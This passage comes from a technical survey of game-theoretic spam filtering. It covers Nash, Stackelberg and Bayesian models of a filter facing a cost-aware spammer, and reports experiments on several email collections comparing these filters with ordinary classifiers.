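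Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) argue in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* that raising λ or μ to meet the new condition and guarantee uniqueness may make the filter worse. A higher λ restricts the filter's weights, and a higher μ makes the imagined spammer so cautious that the filter learns little from training against it. Either way, the filter may draw too loose a boundary around legitimate mail, which leaves room for spam.

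### Finding the equilibrium

Alternating best responses worked in the one-word example, but in other games the players can cycle without settling. Brückner and colleagues use two safer methods. One computes each player's best response to the current pair of choices and moves both players only part of the way there. It measures progress by a weighted sum of how much each player could still gain by switching, which is zero at the equilibrium, and shortens the step until that sum falls by enough.

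The other method, extragradient descent, follows the slopes directly. It takes a trial step, measures the slopes at the new point, and uses them to take the real step from the old point. Looking ahead stops the players from chasing each other. Each step takes little computation because it involves no search for a best response, but the method often needs several thousand steps.

The same theory gives a second filter, the Nash support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) ignores training messages that are safely on the correct side and penalises the rest in proportion to how far they fall short. Its loss curve therefore has a sharp corner, which the theorem doesn't allow. Brückner and colleagues replace the corner with a piece of a cosine curve, whose width is set by a small number δ. If z is the score multiplied by the correct label, the new loss is −z when z is below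 −δ, 0 when z is above δ, and (δ − z)/2 − (δ/π) cos(πz/2δ) in between. The spammer's loss has the same form but treats every message as if its correct label were "legitimate". Both curves bend by the same amount at every score, and the equilibrium is unique if λμ is greater than n Σ aᵢbᵢ.

To check the theory, Brückner and colleagues ran both methods from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. Every run reached the same equilibrium when λμ met the condition, and also when it was as little as a quarter of the required value. At much lower values, some runs didn't converge, and others began to converge to different equilibria.

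### Tests against a simulated spammer

The spam experiments of 2012 used four collections in order of date:

| Collection | Emails | Distinct terms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail from an email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
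| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

Each filter learned from only 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, drawn at random from the 2,000 oldest messages in its collection. The next 2,000 messages were used to choose settings such as λ, and all later messages were used for testing.

The measure was the F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of blocked messages that are spam and R is the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1. The F-measure gives P and R equal weight, so it doesn't reflect how much more most people mind losing a legitimate message than receiving spam.

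In one experiment the spammer was a program that either left the mail alone or altered it as the equilibrium prescribes. These are the average results of 100 runs for ordinary logistic regression and its Nash version:

| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered mail | Nash, unaltered mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
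| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter does worse if the spammer does nothing and better if the spammer plays the equilibrium, and the size of the loss varies a lot. On the provider's mail, it loses 0.033 in the first case and gains 0.013 in the second, so it is better on average only if the probability that the spammer plays the equilibrium is above 72%. On the mailing lists, 14% is enough. The Nash SVM lost less. Compared with an ordinary SVM, it lost 0.016 and gained 0.011 on the provider's mail, and on TREC 2007 it did slightly better even when nobody altered the mail.

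As in the experiment of Dalvi and colleagues, the simulated spammer had exactly the costs that the filter assumed, but it had to work from its own sample of 400 messages, which makes the test a little harder. Its behaviour was at least plausible. Against Nash logistic regression on the provider's mail, it added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and removed 31.2. In the model it could also rewrite legitimate mail, but it added and removed only about one word per message, as one would expect, since most honest senders don't write with spam filters in mind.

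### Tests on later mail

The more interesting experiment used real spam. Brückner and colleagues divided the test mail of each collection into 20 successive periods and compared the filters in each, which makes 80 comparisons. Besides ordinary logistic regression and an ordinary SVM, they tested an SVM with the cosine loss but no spammer, to see whether the new loss alone made a difference. They also tested Invar-SVM, a minimax filter that prepares for a spammer who deletes up to 25 words from each message. The table counts the periods in which a Nash filter was significantly better or worse than each alternative:

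| Alternative | Nash logistic regression better, worse | Nash SVM better, worse |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 59, 5 | 71, 2 |
| SVM | 57, 8 | 65, 2 |
| SVM with the cosine loss | 70, 2 | 74, 2 |
| Invar-SVM | 57, 5 | 57, 3 |

The Nash filters clearly won, although the 80 comparisons are not independent, because the same trained filters appear in all 20 periods of a collection. The experiment shows that the Nash filters held up better than the others as real mail changed, but not that the equilibrium predicts how spammers would react if a provider installed such a filter. The spammers who wrote this mail had never encountered a Nash filter, so they can't have been responding to one. Also, nobody retrained the filters during the test, so some had to classify mail several years newer than their training data, which a working filter would rarely have to do.

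The Nash SVM was only slightly ahead on TREC 2007, which Brückner and colleagues attribute to the short period of the collection, since the mail had little time to change. The advantage also shrank as the training sets grew from 50 messages to 3,200. A large email provider has far more messages than that to learn from, so it may have little to gain from the Nash filters, which took up to 150 times as long to train as the ordinary ones. The smaller advantage with more data also suggests that part of the benefit comes from caution when data are scarce rather than from anticipating spammers, though the experiments can't separate the two.

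In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer tested filters on 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and 40,000 private ones from 2000 to 2007. They trained each filter on 200 messages from the oldest 6,000 and measured the probability that a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one. The Nash filter, which does not require the two sides' losses to be exact opposites, beat an ordinary SVM and logistic regression on both collections. But it did no better than a filter for a game in which the spammer's loss is exactly the negative of the filter's, and it did slightly worse on the public mail.

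The Nash filter did outperform its rivals when the two sides weighted messages differently. In a further test, each spam message the filter missed had a storage cost proportional to its file size, while the spammer valued every spam message equally. The Nash filter could take both facts into account. For almost any share of legitimate mail delivered, it needed less storage than all its rivals, including versions of the SVM and logistic regression that were given the storage costs. The 2012 experiments didn't repeat this test and gave every message equal importance for both players, because Brückner and colleagues had no information about the real costs.

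The least favourable result for the Nash SVM comes from Rota Bulò and colleagues, who tested it on TREC 2007 against an attacker that knows the filter's weights. The attacker changes the words with the largest weights, up to a fixed number of changes. They trained the filters on 1,000 messages from the first 5,000 in the collection and tested them on mail from the next 5,000. They measured the share of spam caught when the filter blocks 1% of legitimate mail, which is closer to what users want than the F-measure. Without an attack, all the filters did about equally well. Under attack, Invar-SVM was more robust than an ordinary SVM, but the Nash SVM was not.

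Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the difference to how evenly a filter spreads its weights. Invar-SVM spread its weights more evenly than the Nash SVM did. When no single word matters much, the attacker has to change many words. Their attacker sees the filter before acting and doesn't play the equilibrium, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. But a spammer can send test messages to find out what a filter blocks, and may then behave more like this attacker than like a player who has to choose without seeing the filter. A game in which the filter moves first fits that case better.

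### What the players have to know

**In these games, each player knows the other's cost function.** Brückner and colleagues explicitly assume this, along with simultaneous choice, rational players and a unique equilibrium. This is a demanding assumption. The filter has to know μ, which sets how much disguising messages adds to the spammer's cost, and how much the spammer values each message. The spammer has to know λ and even the filter's training mail, because both costs are sums over those messages.

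The 2012 game is neither sequential nor Bayesian, although the survey by Dasgupta and Collins groups it with games that are both and lists the spammer as having no information about the filter's utility. In the thesis, Brückner defines Bayesian games separately and describes the prediction game as one of complete information. The game is played only once, even though the contest goes on for years, because Brückner doubts that spammers would accept a loss now to learn something for later. They typically rent networks of hijacked computers and want a profit from each campaign.

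The assumption of known costs caused trouble in the experiments. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate both penalty rates from the 2,000 messages that followed the training mail. This worked for λ but not for μ, because changing μ made almost no difference to the results on those messages, although it made a large difference on later mail. They set μ to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM, which had generally done best on the 2,000 messages across many choices of λ. A filter can thus tune its own penalty on recent mail, but it has to estimate the spammer's penalty for disguising mail in some other way, or guess.

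## A filter that moves first and is observed

A static game leaves out anything the spammer learns from test messages before writing. A sequential game can include this by having the filter move first. Moving first can help the filter, even though the spammer then has a chance to study it.

### What the filter gains by committing

Suppose that in the small game, with k = 1, the filter publicly commits to being strict with probability 3/4 and can't change this later. The spammer then expects a payoff of 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0 from disguised spam and 0 from plain spam. If the spammer breaks the tie by sending plain spam, no spam gets through. The filter's only loss is then from the legitimate mail it loses when strict, which averages 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, compared with a loss of 2 in the Nash equilibrium.

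The filter is strict 3/4 of the time both in the static equilibrium and when it commits first, but the spammer behaves differently. In the static equilibrium, some spam has to be disguised for strictness to be worthwhile. A committed filter stays strict just as often even when there is no disguised spam to catch, so the spammer gains nothing by waiting for it to relax.

The result depends on how the spammer breaks the tie. A spammer who disguised every message would also earn 0, but the filter would lose 1.5 + 5 × 1/4 = 2.75. The filter can avoid this risk with almost no additional loss by being strict 76% of the time. Disguise then earns the spammer −0.04, so plain spam is better for the spammer, and the filter loses 1.52. Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour because the leader can nearly always make the follower prefer that choice with a similar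 small adjustment.

The filter also has to commit to a probability rather than a fixed setting. If it commits to always being strict, it loses 2, which is no better than the Nash equilibrium. The spammer must also see only the probability. A spammer who could see the actual setting before writing each message would send disguised spam whenever the filter was lenient, and the filter would lose 2.75 again.

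Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that if a player can randomise, its equilibrium payoffs as leader are at least as high as its Nash payoffs. The proof assumes that the payoffs are known, however, and a committed filter that gets k wrong can do badly. If it believes that k is 0.8, it is strict 80% of the time and loses 1.6, only slightly more than necessary. If it believes that k is 1.2, it is strict 70% of the time, so the spammer disguises everything and the filter loses 2.9. A filter that is unsure of the spammer's costs should therefore assume that disguise costs less than its best guess.

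### The Stackelberg prediction game

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), Brückner and Scheffer gave the filter the first move in the prediction game they had introduced two years earlier. They argued that a filter can rely on its Nash strategy only if the spammer is rational and also plays a Nash strategy, there is only one equilibrium, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter before writing. A spammer who can probe the filter breaks the last condition.

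The two cost functions have the same form as in the static game. The filter chooses its word weights w, the spammer sees them, and the spammer then chooses the new versions x′ of all messages. The filter's problem is

min over w of [ max over x′ in R(w) of Filter's cost(w, x′) ]

where R(w) is the set of all x′ that minimise Spammer's cost(w, x′). Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The "max" covers ties: if several responses suit the spammer equally well, the filter prepares for the one that hurts it most.

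Bilevel problems are hard in general. Even when every cost and constraint is linear they are NP-hard. Brückner and Scheffer get round this by working out the spammer's response in advance. At the spammer's best response, the slope of the spammer's cost is zero, which gives

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ = −(n bᵢ/μ) / (1 + e^(−w·x′ᵢ))

The spammer changes each word in proportion to its weight, reducing the words that suggest spam and adding those that suggest legitimate mail. The number τᵢ determines how large these changes are. Its magnitude is greater when the message matters more to the spammer, when disguise is easy, and when the filter would otherwise block the message. Because one number per message describes the response, the filter no longer has to consider every possible rewriting of a message with hundreds of thousands of word entries. A standard solver can then search for w and the τᵢ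 together.

This shortcut works only if the value for each word can be any number, including fractions and negative numbers, which have no meaning in a real email. The solver may also stop at weights that are better than all similar ones but not the best overall. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) deals with this second problem by replacing the logistic losses with squared errors, which lets its algorithm find the best weights overall.

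In the Nash equilibrium of the one-word example from the static game, the filter gave the word a weight of 0.35 and the spammer used it in 80% of copies. A filter that moves first chooses a weight of only 0.29 because it takes into account that a higher weight would make the spammer use the word less. The spammer then uses the word in 84% of copies. Both players are slightly better off, with the filter's loss falling from 0.624 to 0.621 and the spammer's from 0.861 to 0.835.

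Brückner and Scheffer also tried a spammer whose loss is simply the message's score. If all messages matter equally, this spammer lowers every score by the same amount, ‖w‖²/μ. Combining this with the loss of an ordinary SVM gives a method that already existed, the SVM with uneven margins. An ordinary SVM requires the same distance from the threshold for every training message, but this one requires more for spam and less for legitimate mail, since the spammer will lower the spam's score. The difference disappears when the penalty for disguising messages is very large.

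### Tests on spam

The spam tests were set up much like the later Nash experiments, with the same four collections, 400 training messages for each filter and 20 successive periods of later mail per collection. The table counts the periods, out of 80, in which each game-based filter had a significantly higher or lower F-measure than the alternative:

| Alternative | Stackelberg, logistic loss: better, worse | Stackelberg, linear loss: better, worse | Nash logistic regression: better, worse |
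|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 69, 6 | 54, 6 | 72, 0 |
| Logistic regression | 57, 5 | 48, 6 | 72, 0 |
| Invar-SVM | 30, 18 | 23, 20 | 40, 6 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16, 14 | 17, 33 | – |

Brückner and Scheffer point out that the logistic Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every other method. Against the Nash filter, though, it won 16 periods and lost 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The Nash filter beat the ordinary filters more consistently than either Stackelberg filter did. A third Stackelberg filter, built on the assumption that the spammer wanted to do as much damage as possible, beat the Nash filter in 2 periods and lost to it in 57.

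These figures give no reason to prefer a Stackelberg filter to a Nash filter, but they are a poor test of the difference. The Stackelberg filter should do better when spammers have studied it, but the senders of this mail, like those in the Nash experiments, could not have studied the filter. A fair test would need spammers, or at least a simulated spammer, responding to each filter.

The model's simulated spammer disguised its messages less when μ, the penalty for disguise, was higher. With μ at 4, it added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and removed 17.6. With μ at 1,024, both averages were below one.

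The Stackelberg filter requires less of the spammer than the Nash filter does. The spammer only has to respond well to a filter already in place, without working out an equilibrium, and it doesn't matter whether the static game has one equilibrium or several. But designing the filter still requires knowing the spammer's cost function, including μ, and assuming that the spammer minimises it.

### When the spammer has several best responses

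The squared penalty on rewriting gives Brückner and Scheffer's spammer exactly one best response, so the "max" in their problem has no effect. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* drops the penalty. Its spammer generates new messages instead of rewriting old ones, by choosing how often each word appears. Several choices may now be equally good for the spammer, and the filter assumes that the spammer will pick the one that is worst for the filter. The same caution led the filter in the small game to be strict 76% of the time instead of 75%.

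It is less clear whether ties matter in this model. To prove that the spammer can have more than one best response, the paper gives two sets of parameters that generate the same message. The spammer's choice between them therefore doesn't change the filter's loss. Other ties might change it, but the proof doesn't give an example. The new model differs from the old one in several other ways, so ties may have little to do with any difference in the results.

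The experiments trained filters on the 2,000 oldest messages in a collection of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and tested them on each later year. They used the P4 score, which is low if a filter handles either spam or legitimate mail badly, whereas the F-measure can be high for a filter that blocks everything if most of the mail is spam. Up to 2001, the new filter generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression, as expected of a filter trained partly on generated spam. From 2003 on, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's filter every year for at least one setting of the amount of generated spam.

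"At least one setting" is a generous standard, because an operator must choose the setting before seeing the future mail. Small amounts of generated spam, 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training set, generally worked best, and 25% was the worst choice in every year except 2003. The results also depended heavily on where the search for a solution started. On 3.2 million Amazon reviews, some of them fake, Brückner and Scheffer's filter did better than the new one at every setting from 2004 to 2006 and worse at every setting from 2012 to 2014.

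*A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* offers a faster way to train Brückner and Scheffer's model, and tests it on mail from other sources instead of later mail. Each filter learned from one of four collections and then classified all four. These are the average percentages of messages classified correctly, with logistic losses throughout:

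| Trained on | Ordinary filter | Stackelberg, 2011 method | Stackelberg, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| TREC 2007 | 57.6 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| Enron | 71.3 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| Ling-Spam | 52.8 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

The three filters scored within 2.4 points of one another on the collection they were trained on, so nearly all of the Stackelberg filters' advantage comes from unfamiliar mail. That advantage is large, but it probably has little to do with anticipating spammers. The ordinary filter trained on TREC 2007 classified only 17.3% of Ling-Spam correctly, about what it would have scored by blocking everything, since 16.6% of Ling-Spam is spam. The Stackelberg filters scored 65% and 70%. A filter designed for disguised spam should block more mail, not less, which suggests that they did better for some other reason, such as relying less on any single word.

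### When the spammer leads

Some models give the spammer the first move instead. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, the spammer chooses how to transform spam, and the filter observes the transformation before setting its rule. Liu and Chawla used the same order in a 2009 model. Brückner and Scheffer objected to both models because a spammer who moves first has to reveal what future spam will look like before the filter commits to anything. This leaves the filter with an ordinary learning problem and, they argued, contradicts the idea of an adversary.

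The order matters even in the small game. Suppose the spammer commits to disguising 2/5 of messages, and the filter measures this rate in incoming mail before choosing its setting. The filter loses 2 either way, and if it breaks the tie by being lenient, the spammer earns 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. A slightly lower rate of disguise would make leniency strictly better for the filter. The three versions of the game compare as follows:

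| Who moves first | Spammer's payoff | Filter's payoff | Share of spam delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −2 | 10% |
| Filter | 0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Spammer | 1.2 | −2 | 40% |

The spammer gains by holding back, since more disguise would make the filter strict.

Kantarcioglu and colleagues model the contest's outcome as a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice is optimal when that player makes it, so neither can rely on a threat that it wouldn't carry out. They assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and that the amount of spam is fixed. The filter compares how likely a message is to be spam or legitimate, weighs this by the harm from each kind of error, and blocks the message if letting it through would do more harm on average. The spammer earns 1 for each delivered message, minus *a* times the total change to the message's attributes, and chooses the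 transformation with the highest average profit after the filter has responded. Kantarcioglu and colleagues also state that once the players reach this equilibrium, neither has a reason to change strategy in later rounds if the number of rounds is fixed.

They tried this on artificial data with six numerical attributes, not on email. The table shows the spammer's average profit per message sent:

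| Cost of a false positive relative to a false negative | Spam left unchanged | Disguise is free (a = 0) | a = 0.2 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

If disguise is free and a false positive is ten times as bad for the filter as a false negative, 98% of spam gets through, because the filter can no longer tell the two kinds of mail apart and does better by delivering everything. But even a modest cost nearly eliminates the benefit of disguise. Kantarcioglu and colleagues concluded that a filter should rely on attributes that are expensive to change. They cite the drop in the proportion of spam in 2005, after operators began stopping home computers from sending mail directly and checking the internet addresses that mail came from, which cost far more to change than words.

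Which side leads may depend on which adapts faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses a spam filter as its example. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can find the best response to it, and the filter is the leader. If the operator retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, their profit that week depends on how the filter reacts, so a sensible spammer plans for that reaction. The spammers are then the leaders, even though they haven't announced anything. This answers Brückner and Scheffer's objection, at least for filters that retrain quickly.

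Zrnic and colleagues also found that the filter may prefer to follow. In their simplest case, senders can shift their features by up to a fixed amount without penalty, and the filter predicts a numerical score. Suppose the limit is 3 units and the true relationship between features and score has strength 1. If the filter leads, senders shift by all 3 units, so the filter gives the features little weight. The senders gain 0.3, and the filter's error rises by 0.45. If the senders lead, they shift by 1 unit, because anything more would make the filter discount the features too heavily. They gain 0.5, and the filter's error rises by only 0.25.

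Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, where neither side ever does worse if the senders lead and both sometimes do better. In simulations the difference disappeared when senders could change little or when 90% of them were honest. In the small game, however, the filter does best by leading. The argument also requires spammers to limit their disguise together. The model treats them as a single player, but a spammer with 200 competitors has little reason to use less disguise for the good of the group.

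### Whether to keep a filter secret

Most operators don't publish their filters, so a model in which the spammer sees every weight gives the spammer too much information, while a static game gives too little. Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* that a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones get through can still learn enough about a hidden filter to evade it with reasonable effort.

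Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that in theory the advantage of moving first vanishes if the follower sees the leader's move with even slight noise. If everyone expects the leader to make a particular move, the follower will treat any sign of a different move as noise and ignore it. The leader can then deviate without changing the follower's response, so the players are back in the static game. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replied that this holds only if players never randomise. If they may randomise and the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one.

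A cost of observation is a harder problem to overcome. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. A follower who can predict the move won't pay to check it. This result may apply to spam filters, since spammers observe them by sending test messages, which have a very small cost.

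In the small game, this uncertainty doesn't change what the filter should do. Its equilibrium strategy is to be strict 3/4 of the time whether or not the spammer is watching, and only its loss changes, from 2 to 1.5. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) found the same overlap between the two cases in many games where a defender spreads limited protection over several targets. The overlap often didn't hold when the attacker could hit several targets at once, which is closer to what a spammer does. It also doesn't hold in the one-word example, where the best weight is 0.29 if the spammer is watching and 0.35 if not, although guessing wrong raises the filter's loss by less than 0.003.

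An operator could also choose to let spammers observe the filter. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the extra prediction error caused by hiding a classifier. It gives a condition under which this price is positive, so that publishing the classifier is the better policy. In the small game, the corresponding figure is 0.5, because the filter does 0.5 better when the spammer can see its commitment. But this requires the operator to publish the probability of strictness while hiding the setting used for each message. The operator can't do this with a filter that has fixed weights, because anyone who knows the weights can work out whether a message will pass.

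Their main example is credit scoring, where many of the people who try to raise their scores are honest applicants. Email also has honest senders, such as newsletter writers, who want to know how to avoid being blocked. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work on hidden scoring rules that people learn about from the results of others like them, so some groups learn more than others. Secrecy may have a similar effect in email, because a spammer who sends millions of messages can learn far more about a filter than someone who sends one newsletter a month.

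## A filter that holds a prior over the spammer's costs

In the small game, a filter that commits first can guard against misjudging k, the cost of disguise, by assuming a value below its best guess. But a single value can't represent much of what an operator may know, for example that most spammers never disguise their messages while a few put great effort into it. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) instead gives the filter a prior over the spammer's costs. The model, which Brückner and Scheffer also worked on, extends their prediction games to a spammer whose costs the filter doesn't know.

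### What the spammer knows and the filter doesn't

As in the static game, the filter chooses word weights w, which give message i a score of w·xᵢ. It now tries to make the score equal the label yᵢ, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Statisticians call this regression. The spammer rewrites message xᵢ as x′ᵢ and aims for a target score zᵢ. With squared losses, the costs are:

Filter's cost = Σ aᵢ (w·x′ᵢ − yᵢ)² + ‖w‖²

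Spammer's cost = Σ cᵢ (w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The numbers aᵢ and cᵢ measure how much the score of message i matters to the filter and to the spammer, respectively. Because rewriting always carries the same penalty, cᵢ measures how much the spammer wants the target score relative to the trouble of getting it. A high cᵢ therefore describes a spammer who disguises mail readily, as a low k does in the small game.

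If every target is 0, the players disagree only about spam, as in the static game.

The list of all the cᵢ, written c, is the spammer's type. The filter knows only a prior q over the possible lists. Both players know everything else, including the targets and the filter's own costs. A strategy for the spammer is a function σ that gives a complete set of rewritten messages for each possible c. The filter can't see c, so it has to choose one list of weights for all types. The pair (w, σ) is a Bayesian equilibrium if:

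- for each c, the messages σ(c) minimise the spammer's cost, given w
- the weights w minimise the filter's cost averaged over q, given σ.

### How far the spammer moves the score

For squared losses, there is an exact formula for the spammer's best response. At the best x′ᵢ, the slope of the spammer's cost is zero:

cᵢ (w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ) w + (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) = 0

Multiplying this by w gives an equation for the new score alone, with the solution

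w·x′ᵢ = (w·xᵢ + cᵢ‖w‖² zᵢ) / (1 + cᵢ‖w‖²)

The new score is a weighted average of the old score and the target. Putting it back into the first equation gives the message itself:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − [cᵢ (w·xᵢ − zᵢ) / (1 + cᵢ‖w‖²)] w

Suppose a spam message scores 1, the target is 0, and ‖w‖² is 1. A spammer with c = 1 lowers the score to 0.5, one with c = 3 lowers it to 0.25, and one with c = 9 lowers it to 0.1. Each increase in c has less effect than the one before, because less of the score is left to remove.

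The formula also shows a weakness of squared losses. If a spam message already scores −0.5, a spammer with a target of 0 incurs a cost to raise its score, making a message that already passes the filter look more suspicious. No real spammer would do this. The logistic losses of the static game avoid the problem because a lower score is always better for the spammer.

Substituting the new scores into the filter's cost and averaging over the prior gives

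E_q [ Σ aᵢ ( (w·xᵢ + cᵢ‖w‖² zᵢ) / (1 + cᵢ‖w‖²) − yᵢ )² ] + ‖w‖²

where E_q is the average over q. It is tempting to minimise this over w and call the result the equilibrium, but that solves a different game. The expression judges each w by the disguise that this w would provoke, which is how a filter reasons if it moves first and spammers can see it. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the filter takes the spammer's strategy as given. The two calculations can give quite different weights.

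### One word and two types

In the earlier one-word example, the only message is a spam that contains the word, so x = 1. The filter's target score is 1 and the spammer's is 0. Half of spammers have c = 0 and never disguise anything, while the other half have c = 20 and are eager to disguise their messages. With a = 1, the eager type's best response is x′ = 1/(1 + 20w²), which one can read as the share of copies that use the word.

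For given spammer strategies, the filter's best weight is the average of x′ divided by one plus the average of x′². Solving both conditions together gives w = 0.40, with eager spammers using the word in 23% of copies. This weight is about halfway between 0.50, which the filter would choose if it knew the spammer never disguised mail, and 0.31, which it would choose if it knew the spammer was eager.

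Suppose the filter plans for a single spammer with the prior's mean, c = 10. It chooses a weight of 0.36 because it expects the word in only 43% of copies. Under the true prior, the average across both types is 62%. Raising c from 0 to 10 adds much more disguise than raising it from 10 to 20, so a spammer with c = 10 disguises the word more than the two types do on average. Planning for the mean therefore makes the filter give the word too little weight.

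The gap grows as the prior spreads out around the same mean:

| Prior, always with a mean of 10 | Filter's weight in equilibrium | Average share of copies with the word |
|---|---|---|
| c is certainly 10 | 0.36 | 43% |
| c is 5 or 15, equally likely | 0.37 | 46% |
| c is 0 or 20, equally likely | 0.40 | 62% |
| c is 0 (90% likely) or 100 (10% likely) | 0.48 | 90% |

In the last case, nearly all spammers are harmless and a few extreme ones account for the whole mean, so the filter does best by trusting the word almost as much as it would without any disguise.

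The mistake of using the prior's mean adds little to the filter's average cost when the prior is narrow. With types 0 and 20, it raises that cost from 0.751 to 0.753 if spammers keep to their equilibrium strategies. With types 0 and 100, the cost rises from 0.57 to 0.59.

If spammers can see the filter, however, the comparison for types 0 and 20 is reversed. The weight of 0.36 then has an average cost of 0.740, less than the 0.751 of the equilibrium weight, because a lower weight gives eager spammers less reason to drop the word. The filter that used the mean has made a mistake that happens to help it. A fair comparison would let both filters take the spammers' reaction into account:

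| | Filter uses the whole prior | Filter uses the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides choose at once | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Filter moves first | 0.30 | 0.21 |

When the filter moves first, its average cost is 0.734 if it uses the full prior and 0.749 if it uses only the mean. Using the full prior is better in both games, but the order of moves affects the weight more than the choice between the full prior and its mean.

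### When there is only one equilibrium

Großhans and colleagues gave conditions under which their game has a unique equilibrium, but only for squared losses. Guo, Jordan and Lin extended the result to a wider class of games in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. Their extension requires each player's cost to be smooth and convex in that player's own choice, which allows logistic losses as well as squared ones. It also requires the range of possible choices to include its edges and have no gaps.

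Their method rests on the same idea as the uniqueness proof for the static game. At an equilibrium (w\*, σ\*), no player can lower its cost by moving towards any other choice. If g_F is the slope of the filter's cost at that point and g_S(c) is the slope for a spammer of type c, then for every alternative (w, σ)

E_q [ (w − w\*)·g_F + (σ(c) − σ\*(c))·g_S(c) ] ≥ 0

Mathematicians call a condition of this form a variational inequality. Guo and colleagues proved that its solutions are exactly the Bayesian equilibria, so they could use existing theorems about such inequalities. The new difficulty is that σ is a function, so if c can take infinitely many values, the solution has to specify infinitely many sets of messages.

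The game has exactly one equilibrium if the slopes are strictly monotone and the players' choices are bounded. Strict monotonicity means that for any two different points P and Q, the change in slopes from P to Q, multiplied by the move from P to Q and averaged over the prior, is positive. The proof for the static game required the same condition without the averaging. If the choices are unbounded, a stronger condition is enough: the averaged product must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between P and Q.

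These conditions are sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. The one-word game with types 0 and 20 violates strict monotonicity, yet it has only one equilibrium. A higher weight makes eager spammers use the word less, which lowers the filter's best weight, so the actual and best weights can be equal at only one value.

Finding a Bayesian equilibrium is hard in general, and even deciding whether a game has one without randomisation is NP-hard. Convex costs make the problem manageable, and Guo and colleagues give two algorithms that provably converge. One extrapolates along the direction of the last step, computes the gradients at the point it reaches, and uses them to take the next step. It needs only one set of gradients per iteration, while the extragradient method that Brückner and colleagues used for the static game needs two.

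The other algorithm is for priors with a finite number of types. A solution then contains one set of filter weights and, for each type, a full set of rewritten messages. With 50 words, 500 messages and ten types, that is 50 + 50 × 500 × 10 = 250,050 numbers. In each round, the algorithm draws one type from the prior and updates only the filter's weights and that type's messages, so the work per round doesn't grow with the number of types. If the stronger version of the condition holds, the average squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

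### Tests against a spammer drawn from the prior

Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian strategy with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. Later experiments with the same cost functions tested known c and uncertain c separately.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, studied the case with a known c and a learner that moves first. In their example, a wine company predicts quality scores from eleven measurements, and a rival falsifies the measurements to push every score towards 0. They trained a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) and a game-based version on two-thirds of a set of 4,898 white wines, then let the rival alter the rest. As c increased, the ridge regression's error grew, while the game-based version's error stayed almost constant. The two errors coincided as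 c approached 0, since a rival who doesn't care about the scores changes nothing.

Guo and colleagues tested uncertainty about c on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. Most of its features describe how often particular words and characters occur, and others measure runs of capital letters. In each of ten trials, they drew 500 emails for training and another 500 for testing. They then drew 500 sets of the spammer's costs from the prior and altered the test mail accordingly. They compared four filters:

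- ridge regression, which ignores the spammer
- a Nash filter, which replaces the prior by its mean
- a Bayesian filter trained with the 2013 algorithm of Großhans and colleagues, which repeatedly updates an approximate solution and has no guarantee of converging
- a Bayesian filter trained with a new method, which draws random costs from the prior and adjusts the weights to lower the filter's average cost.

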